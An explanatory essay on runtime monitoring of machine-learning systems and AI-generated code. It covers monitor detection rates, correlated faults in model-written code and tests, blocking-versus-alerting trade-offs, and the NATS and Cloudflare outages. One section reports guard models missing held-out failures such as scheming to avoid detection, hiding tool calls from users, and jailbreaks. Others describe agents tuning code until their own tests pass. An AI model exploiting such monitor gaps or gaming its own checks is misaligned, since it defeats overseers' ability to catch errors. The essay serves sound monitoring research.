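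A specified monitor does not have to learn the boundary of acceptable behaviour from examples, because somebody provides it. A rule that requires 72 readings can catch a short file on the first night, without any earlier example of one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes specified safety monitors as well established and effective when engineers can measure the relevant states and identify and formalise the hazards.

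Dario and colleagues work on software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. These conditions are difficult to meet there because nobody can easily write down which pixels make up a runway. Much generated code processes tables and numbers, and rules about counts, totals and units are easier to write, but somebody still has to think of the hazard. The rule about 72 readings would not detect the Fahrenheit file, which contains the right number of readings.

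### New inputs and wrong outputs

Even a monitor that detected new inputs perfectly would not reliably detect errors. A script that averages temperatures correctly will still be correct during its first frost or heatwave, while a script that prints the median instead of the mean can be wrong on an ordinary night.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor for an image-classifying neural network should detect the inputs the network misclassifies, whether or not they resemble its training data. They call the inputs it classifies correctly its scope.

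One example uses a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. At three increasing levels of brightness, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious level of brightness at which the images stop being normal.

Suppose a perfect novelty detector receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 at that first level of brightness. It flags all the bright images and none of the originals. The published accuracies would give the following results.

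| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as new** | 804 | 196 |
| **Accepted as familiar** | 937 | 63 |

The detector always identifies correctly whether an input is novel, yet about 80% of its alarms are false and it misses about a quarter of the network's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024) points out that even the training data often contains images that the network gets wrong. A monitor that treats everything in the training data as safe therefore learns to accept some errors.

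Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on 27 datasets of unfamiliar images. They found that good scores for detecting novelty could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor detected errors best. Removing misclassified images from the monitors' training data improved the monitors. The equivalent for generated code would be to remove runs with known errors from the log before training a monitor on it.

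### Errors that look ordinary to a monitor

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested whether simple runtime checks detect a wrong but valid request. The test used AI agents with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Gurram's software intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one important argument with another valid one, for example by changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The altered call still satisfied the tool's schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. Because the tools were simulators, a program could calculate the right answer and compare it with the agent's.

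Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task with and without the change. The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the run with the change called at least one tool and none of its calls failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly.

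One of the checks stopped an agent at its second schema or tool error. It fired on 12 of 374 altered runs (3.2%) and on 13 runs of the same tasks without the change (3.5%), so it did not help detect the corruption. Manchester and London are both valid cities, so the call still ran normally after one was swapped for the other. A generated script that opens the wrong station's file would pass this kind of check for the same reason.

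Comparing the argument with the user's request could reveal the error, because the request still mentions London. When Gurram tried this on recorded runs, it separated altered runs from unaltered ones. But the experiment had created exactly the mismatch the comparison looked for, so he treats the result only as a direction for further work. The comparison would also miss an error in the request itself.

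Gurram's results also show why counting only the wrong answers a monitor withholds can be misleading. With GPT-4o-mini, the full monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have achieved most of that reduction, lowering the share to 37.1%.

Those figures came from a crude text comparison. When Gurram used the calculated answers instead, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers to 186 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, 100 of those tasks had wrong answers, while 130 would be expected in a random selection of the same size. Some of the difference may reflect variation between runs. The models are old and the set-up caused many formatting errors, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

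### Monitors tested on failures left out of their training

It is difficult to test a monitor on failures nobody has anticipated, because the testers have to anticipate them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solved this by leaving seven known kinds of failure out of the data they used to train their own monitors, then testing the monitors on those failures.

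The basic monitor was a guard model, a language model trained to score how likely a chatbot conversation is to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues added two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal activations are from their average on safe conversations, adjusted for how much they normally vary in each direction. The other used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

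The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that the monitors caught when they used the model Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures like those in training | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
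| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the three monitors detected 38.8%, 44.8% and 45.7% of failures on average, but these figures include the familiar failures in the first row. For the seven kinds omitted from training, the averages are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. Novelty detection therefore helped, but the best combination still missed about 60% of these failures.

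The monitors caught almost none of the insecure code, the only one of the seven sets made up of program code. They read the code as text and never observed it running, so this result does not test a runtime monitor on generated programs. The rates for false claims about tools were near zero because every tool call in the training data succeeded and was labelled "safe", so the guard model had apparently learned that tool calls were harmless.

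Training on more kinds of failure helped only sometimes. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven omitted kinds and tested them on the remaining one. This worked much better for scheming and hidden tool calls than combining the alarms of models that had each trained on one extra kind. It made little difference for most of the other kinds.

The researchers also measured how often treating novelty as a warning sign causes false alarms. They translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which was unfamiliar to the monitors. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added, even though each of these monitors flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations.

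After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector, the false-alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and the average share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%. A few examples can therefore remove most of the false alarms from a new but harmless kind of input, but somebody first has to establish that the examples are harmless.

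## When one model writes the code, the tests and the monitor

When one person writes a program and a colleague writes its tests, the colleague may notice that the programmer misunderstood the task. An AI model can write the code, the tests and the monitor in a single conversation, so one misunderstanding can end up in all three.

Uncaught mistakes in a model's earlier code may matter more than any general weakness of generated code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents (AI models that edit and run code) chains of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. When the earlier code had passed hidden tests, the agents did one percentage point worse on average building on their own code than on the developers' code. When their own code contained a mistake that nobody had caught, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage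 points more often than the same request on the developers' code.

### Independent and shared misreadings

The chance that wrong code gets past a monitor is

P(code is wrong) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the code is wrong)

A misreading shared by the code and the monitor raises the second factor. For example, the meteorologist asks for a "daily mean", meaning the average of all 72 readings. A model could instead use the midpoint between the day's highest and lowest temperatures, as some weather records do. If 60 readings are 10 °C and 12 are 22 °C, the average is 12 °C and the midpoint is 16 °C. Both are plausible and lie between the lowest and highest readings. Even the hand-worked test with 10, 12 and 14 would not reveal the mistake, because their average and midpoint are both 12.

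Suppose a model writes the midpoint script 10% of the time. A monitor calculates the daily mean separately and fires if the two results differ. If the monitor also uses the midpoint 10% of the time, independently of the script, then 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of scripts are wrong and get past it. If the monitor always repeats the script's misreading, then 10% of scripts are wrong and get past it, the same as with no monitor.

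Whether the script and the monitor share a misreading or misread independently, each is wrong 10% of the time, so measuring them separately would not reveal the difference. If they misread independently, the monitor is wrong and the script right 9% of the time, which causes false alarms that somebody may investigate. A shared misreading looks better from outside because the script and the monitor never disagree.

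### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers had the same worry about human programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and a vote decides the output. The case for the method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

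Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote their own program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

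If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same input is

1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

where P(none fails) is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The measured failure rates give about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

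About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed this fault on a weak grasp of geometry rather than on the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

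They tested versions of only one small program and did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Their count of joint failures also includes inputs on which two versions gave different wrong answers. A monitor that compares the versions would flag those inputs, so the count is only an upper limit on the failures it would miss.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could confirm that very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion runs. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about three trillion tests without a joint failure.

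### Programs written by different models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

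Geometry was again the main source of shared faults. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Switching agents often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

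Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group can easily outvote it. A vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs from twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁ × F₂ / T failures. For example, two programs that each fail four of 20 tests should share about 0.8 failures. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than the formula predicts. On edge cases, such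 as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%.

Some of this overlap may arise because certain tests are harder than others. But the researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that many had the same underlying fault, sometimes when they failed different tests.

Voting worked better when the programs came from different models. Groups of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement they would have if the programs failed independently, and groups from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference. The best pair of models was correct 97% of the time, but the stronger of the two was correct 98% of the time on its own. Most of the models are small or old. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

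### Tests written from faulty code

In these experiments, each program was a separate attempt at the task, but a model that writes tests after writing the code has the faulty code in its context. Suppose it reads the midpoint script and writes a test with the readings 10, 10, 10 and 22. If it works out the expected answer from the code, it will write 16, although the true mean is 13. The test will then pass because of the error and fail if somebody corrects the script.

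In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes, using five models on Python tasks. They collected programs that gave wrong answers but passed at least half of the reference tests. When the faulty program was already in the conversation, the models' tests detected about 14% of the faults. When the same model started a new conversation with only the task description, its tests detected 25%.

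The researchers also counted how often a test made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, even if the test passed. Tests written from the description alone triggered these differences less often in many cases, yet they detected more faults. Many of the other tests had apparently triggered the fault but passed anyway. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own work did not eliminate the difference in detection.

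Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose hard-to-find faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests for generated code detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had an explicit specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

Common measures of test quality can hide the problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with the wrong expected result passes on the faulty code and counts towards coverage, the share of code that the tests execute. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage could be a moderate or strong guide to bug detection when models wrote the tests from correct code, but was only a weak guide when they wrote them from faulty code.

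Coding agents usually revise their code until their own tests pass, which makes a pass even weaker evidence that the code is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents extend programs in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' own tests passed in about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests and 77% of the stages that passed them.

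### Where the expected answer comes from

The expected outputs in generated tests seem to be a greater weakness than the inputs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) tested code that a model had written on inputs that the same model chose. The code passed up to 5% more often than on the real tests when a correct program supplied the expected outputs, and up to 40% more often when the model supplied them.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model repairs programs after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. After such an update, a program may still run but give different results, for example by printing 3 where it used to print "Priority.HIGH". Running the old program on the old software gives the correct output for any test input.

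In the main experiment, tests with typical inputs missed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input derived from the release notes reduced this to 6.5%. Tests written by the model that made the repair worked no worse than tests from other models, and the strongest model's tests worked best. This suggests that having the same model write the repair and the tests does less harm when the tests' expected answers come from another source, although the comparison covered only 21 tasks and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

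Those repairs combined ready-made pieces of code, but the researchers also had models write whole programs. The table shows how many of the wrong programs got through, counting only those that ran without errors on the typical input.

| Model that wrote the repair | Typical inputs only | With the unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

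GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but nearly half of those passed even the better test. A stronger model's mistakes can be fewer but harder to catch.

### Generated postconditions

Most new scripts have no older version to supply the correct answers, but a monitor can still check a postcondition, which is an assertion about a procedure's result. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives examples of faulty postconditions generated for a function that returns the largest number in a list. One raised a false alarm by rejecting the correct answer, −2, for the list −5, −2, −10. Another missed an error by accepting 20 for the list 5, 2, 10.

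Models can write useful postconditions from plain-language descriptions. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), generated postconditions caught 64 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs in Java projects. In the best setting, at least one of ten attempts agreed with the tests of the correct code for 75% of functions. For the other quarter, every attempt rejected some correct behaviour. Even when one of the ten attempts is right, someone has to work out which one it is.

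In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models written requirements for ten real bugs without showing them the code. The resulting checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software, as a useful check should, but their accuracy varied widely between bugs and models. Ten bugs are too few to estimate that accuracy reliably.

Even a mathematical proof does not solve the problem if the same model writes both the program and the condition the proof checks. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves whether code meets its stated conditions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three different postconditions for the same procedure. The verifier accepted all three, but one was too weak and another too strong. Tests with known answers revealed both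 mistakes.

To estimate how many errors a postcondition would miss, one can make small faulty changes to the program and count how many of the altered versions the postcondition rejects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) does this, but treats the original program as correct. If the midpoint script were the original, it would satisfy a postcondition requiring the midpoint, and that postcondition could reject every altered version.

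A monitor also needs preconditions, which state which inputs the program has to handle. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) shows that without them, automatic tools report bugs on inputs the program was never meant to accept. In the temperature script, a precondition that requires at least one reading would direct the meteorologist to the missing data instead of the calculation.

### Who should write the monitor

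The main argument for letting models write monitors is that otherwise there may be none. Most requirements exist only in ordinary language, and Ferrando notes that turning them into formal rules takes a lot of work and often introduces errors. A model can draft such rules for every script it writes, including rules specific to the script's task.

Chen and colleagues offer some direct support. They asked GPT-5.6-luna for test inputs, showing it only the release notes and the visible requirements. With up to three of its inputs per task, 7.0% of the wrong repairs got through, close to the 6.5% that got through with the researchers' own input.

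Asking a model to judge finished code works much less well. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The models could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time on average. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by more than 15 points. An agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so they were probably harder to recognise than average.

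The argument for fixed rules is that they are written without reference to the request, so they cannot repeat a model's misreading of it. For example, the row-count thresholds in Khurana's ADP-MA apply regardless of what the model assumed. People can also inspect such rules once and use them for many programs. However, no general rule about row counts or missing values would detect that a script prints the midpoint instead of the mean.

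Ferrando proposes letting models suggest rules but using formal methods to turn those rules into monitors and enforce them. The monitor then applies each rule exactly as written, and no model decides case by case whether to make an exception. A rule can still be wrong, so somebody has to read it, but a one-line rule is easier to read than a long program.

Using separate agents to write the code and its checks also helps. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent offers an independent check only if it has not picked up the builder's interpretation from its code, tests or explanations. It is still unclear whether a fresh conversation is enough or a different model is also needed. Konstantinou and colleagues improved fault detection with a fresh conversation, and Nogueira and colleagues reduced shared failures by mixing models.

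A person can also expose a misreading shared by the code, tests and monitor with one well-chosen example. If the meteorologist works out by hand that the mean of 10, 10, 10 and 22 is 13, the midpoint script fails that check, and so does a monitor based on the same misreading.

### Reports from companies

Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

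The respondents judged for themselves whether AI was involved, and Undo has a commercial interest in the result. The figure also counts organisations with at least one incident, so it is a poor guide to how often generated code fails. If a company makes 100 releases containing generated code in six months, and one release in 60 causes an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 81%.

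The survey also found that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the engineers fully understand it. Engineers who don't fully understand the code are less likely to notice when its tests and monitor contain the same mistake.

Hidden tests give defect counts that do not depend on opinion, but only for benchmark tasks. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the best model completed 84% of requests and the weakest 66%, counting requests that failed because of earlier mistakes as failures. In 23% to 43% of the chains, depending on the model, work on a later request broke something that had worked. Many of the projects were small, and the tests could not measure everything a user might want. Neither these results nor the survey includes a failure rate for people doing the same work, so they cannot show whether AI-written code causes more incidents than human-written code.

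## What to do when a monitor fires

Detecting an error prevents harm only if the monitor fires before anyone acts on the output and the response does less damage than the error would have. Suppose the temperature script emails its mean at 6 a.m. to a heating company, which uses it to set the day's boiler output. If the monitor fires at 6.10, the company has already used the wrong number. A false alarm at 5.50 that stops the email would leave the company without a correct number it needed.

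The time available also depends on whether someone can undo the output. The meteorologist can correct a wrong database entry the next morning, so an alert may be enough. An email, a payment or a command to a machine is much harder to undo, so the monitor has to act before it is sent. Most of the evidence on how to respond comes from ordinary software and control engineering, and only one study tests responses on generated code.

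### How many alarms are real

Suppose a program produces a million outputs a day and 1 in 10,000 is wrong. Its monitor detects 90% of the wrong outputs and fires on 0.2% of the correct ones, which is the false-alarm rate of a range learned from 999 correct runs.

| | The monitor fires | The monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The output is wrong** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **The output is right** | 2,000 | 997,900 | 999,900 |
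| **Total** | 2,090 | 997,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,090 alarms, or about 4%, are real. Right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If someone spends five minutes on each alarm, 2,090 alarms take 174 hours, or a day's work for about 22 people. A script that runs once a night with the same monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 16 months. The share of alarms that were real would be no higher, but the meteorologist could easily check every one.

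### When blocking pays

Let L be the cost of releasing a wrong output and H the cost of holding a right one. Over a day, a blocking monitor prevents 90 wrong outputs from reaching anyone, which saves 90L. It also holds 2,000 right ones, which costs 2,000H. Blocking therefore pays when 90L is greater than 2,000H, or

L / H > 2,000 / 90 ≈ 22

Blocking is better than alerting only if releasing a wrong output costs more than about 22 times as much as holding a right one. The ten wrong outputs that the monitor misses don't affect this threshold, because they are released either way. If holding a right payment costs £5 in complaints and releasing a wrong one costs £100, the ratio is 20 and an alert is the better choice. If releasing a wrong payment costs £1,000, the monitor should block.

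In general, the break-even ratio is (1 − p)f / (pd), the number of false alarms for each real one. The table shows how this ratio changes when one of the three rates changes.

| Change | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Blocking pays when L/H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,090 | 4% | 22 |
| The monitor detects every wrong output | 2,100 | 5% | 20 |
| False alarms fall to 0.02% | 290 | 31% | 2.2 |
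| 1 in 100 outputs is wrong | 10,980 | 82% | 0.22 |

Better detection hardly helps here, but cutting false alarms tenfold makes blocking worthwhile in many more cases. The last row may apply to a newly generated script that nobody has used much. If the script is wrong 1% of the time, blocking is worthwhile even when a held output does four times as much harm as a wrong one.

These figures are averages over all alarms, but some alarms are much more likely to be real than others. If a particular alarm has probability q of being real, blocking is the better choice when L/H exceeds (1 − q)/q. A mean of −326 °C is certainly wrong, so the script should never send it. A mean of 33 °C, one degree above the learned limit, probably reflects a hot day. A monitor can therefore have two thresholds, blocking at the wider one and only sending an alert at the narrower one.

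### Five responses

The cost of holding an output also depends on what happens next.

| Response | In the temperature script | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the program | The script sends nothing until someone restarts it | Users who can wait, and a way to restart without running into the same input again |
| Reject one input | The script leaves out the station whose file failed the check | A way to identify the bad input, and a record of it so that someone can process it later |
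| Use the last good value | The script sends yesterday's mean, marked with its date | A stored value that is still close enough to be useful |
| Switch to a simpler program | A short script that someone has checked by hand calculates the mean | A trusted program that can do the essential part of the job, and enough time for it to take over |
| Ask a person | The meteorologist looks at the files before the mean goes out | Someone who is free before the deadline and can tell whether the output is right |

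Stopping is the easiest response to program but often the most disruptive. If the program with a million daily outputs stopped at every alarm, it would stop every 41 seconds. Stopping can also leave work half done. If the temperature script has saved results for two of its three stations, someone has to add the third or remove the other two. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which apply a group of changes together or not at all.

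### Stopping everything: the UK air traffic failure

On 28 August 2023, software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers stopped working for six hours. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline filed a valid plan. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, then added waypoints, the named positions that define a route.

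The software had to extract the part of the route that lay in British airspace.

1. It found the point where the flight would enter British airspace.
2. It looked for an exit point, accepting only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan. The two best candidates were not.
3. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan did contain a DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
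4. The software took this as a match, which produced a route that left British airspace long before entering it.
5. Because such a route is impossible, the software raised a critical error and disconnected itself from the controllers' system.

The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. None of the more than 15 million plans the software had processed since 2018 had contained this combination of waypoints. NATS, the company that runs the service, had specified how to handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer had left that logic out of the code.

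Staff then had to enter flight data by hand, which reduced capacity from about 800 plans an hour to about 60. NATS limited traffic, at one point allowing only 30 flights an hour from the airports it could restrict. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

NATS said it designed the software to stop because a wrong route on a controller's screen could endanger aircraft, the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, and stopping alerts an engineer immediately. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The manufacturer said that setting a plan aside would mean losing the original message, which could corrupt later updates that depend on it.

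There was also some time to find the fault. According to NATS, the controllers' system always holds flight data for the next four hours. But that data becomes less accurate as flights change their routes and times, so NATS estimated that it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours.

After long discussions with NATS, the Civil Aviation Authority's panel still held that the system should have isolated the flight plan. The check correctly stopped a wrong route, but the response also held back every other plan. Staff can enter 60 plans an hour, so they could easily have dealt with the isolated one.

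A more limited response could also have met most of NATS's and the manufacturer's concerns. Each time a plan fails, the software could set it aside, along with any later messages about the same flight, and alert an engineer. It would stop only if several plans failed within a few minutes. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should not have let the backup receive data that had already stopped the main system.

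Recovery took so long partly because the bad plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the software, it received the plan and stopped again. The log recorded that an error had occurred but did not identify the plan. More than four hours passed before NATS called the manufacturer, whose engineers found a solution within about half an hour. They moved the waiting messages to a separate queue, which isolated the bad plan and let the others through. A monitor that stops a program should therefore record which input caused the alarm and withhold that input when the program restarts.

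NATS calculated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 extra people and £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that this was not justified.

### Keeping the last good value: the Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites. One of its services scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model that calculates the score relies on a file listing its features, the traits it uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every server, because bots change their tactics quickly.

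In its report on the outage of 18 November 2025, Cloudflare (2025) explains that the file normally contained about 60 features. The server software had a limit of 200 so that it could reserve memory in advance. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that generated the file did not specify which database to read, so it began to return duplicate columns from a second one, which took the file past the limit.

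The software checked the limit and detected the oversized file before using it. But it had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The limit worked like a structural monitor whose only response was to stop the program, although it was not there to monitor the data.

The first errors reached customers' traffic at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. They stopped production of new files at 14:24 and had sent out an earlier, correct file by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by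 17:06.

Suppose the software had made the same check but rejected the new file and kept the old one. The servers would have continued with a file that was five minutes old, and visitors would have noticed nothing. The software would also have rejected each later bad file from the updated part of the database. Once every new file was bad, the stored one would have slowly gone out of date, and Cloudflare would have become a little worse at recognising new bots. The engineers would still have needed an alarm, but they could have looked for the cause while the websites kept working. They eventually fixed the problem by restoring an old file by hand, about three hours after the first errors.

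Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, reaches much the same conclusion. It says that validated defaults would have let traffic through, at worst with less finely tuned bot detection. It adds that the main program could also have contained the failure by letting requests pass with an acceptable default score, even if the bot service crashed.

The choice of default matters, though. Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Any customer who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors too. This failure was less visible than an error page, and a customer might well have mistaken the blocked requests for a surge in bot traffic.

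In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Its software now uses the last good configuration if it can. Otherwise, a service either "fails open", letting traffic through with reduced functions, or "fails closed" and refuses it, which the company has decided case by case. The bot service fails open. Cloudflare also now sends out most configuration changes in stages, so a similar file should affect only a small part of its traffic before the system detects the problem.

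Reusing the last good value works well for a list of features, because the list changes slowly, but badly for measurements. If the temperature script sends yesterday's mean after a sudden frost, the heating company gets a plausible number that may be ten degrees too high. The script should at least mark the number with its date and stop reusing it after a day or two.

### Switching to a simpler program

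A second copy of a program protects against broken hardware but not against faults in the code, as the British flight-planning backup showed. *GURU* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI agents in engineering, notes that faults shared by identical copies are also the main concern of this kind with digital controls in nuclear power. The established defence there is to use different designs. NATS does this for radar and radio, but told the panel that the cost of developing and checking different software was the main obstacle to wider use.

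Different programs can also share faults, as the experiments with independently written versions found. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned whether diversity makes software more robust and proposed using simple software to keep complex software in check. This design, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- a complex program that does the job well but that nobody has fully verified
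- a simple program that does the job less well but that engineers have verified
- a decision module that monitors the system and switches to the simple program when necessary.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system with a simple backup program to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup can be very limited. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose backup is a predefined roll and pull to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

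The decision module has to switch early enough for the simple program to succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the simple program can keep the system safe from then on. A state can be admissible but not recoverable, as when a car has not yet hit a wall but can no longer brake in time.

For example, suppose generated code controls a water heater that must never exceed 90 °C, and the simple program just turns the heater off. The water can warm by another 4 degrees afterwards because the heating element is still hot, so only temperatures up to 86 °C are recoverable. If the monitor takes a reading every 10 seconds and the water can warm by 0.2 degrees a second, it could rise another 2 degrees before the next reading. The decision module therefore has to switch at

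90 − 4 − (0.2 × 10) = 84 °C

A monitor that fired at 90 °C would detect the danger but could not prevent the water from overheating. If the monitor checked every second instead of every ten seconds, the generated code could run until the water reached 85.8 °C.

Sha's student Crenshaw (2008) argues that the idea applies beyond control systems, to any pair of algorithms where one is safe and the other has better features. For instance, a generated temperature script might estimate missing readings from neighbouring stations, while its backup could average only complete files and otherwise report that there is no data. If the monitor fires on the estimates, the heating company still gets a correct mean on most nights. Unlike the heater, the script has no physical state to bring under control, so the backup can start at any time before the deadline.

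The design is attractive for generated code because the complex program can change often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope that engineers could replace a language model or other unverified component without repeating the safety argument, as long as the monitor and the backup stay the same. It adds that nobody had precisely stated the conditions for this to work, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them.

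*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple backup program and the decision module both run correctly. Someone therefore has to verify them properly, and a model that misread the task could repeat its mistake in the backup, the decision module and the main program. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that engineers must look for anything the backup shares with the main program, such as sensors, power or memory. If one weather station switches to Fahrenheit, for example, both programs will average the same wrong readings.

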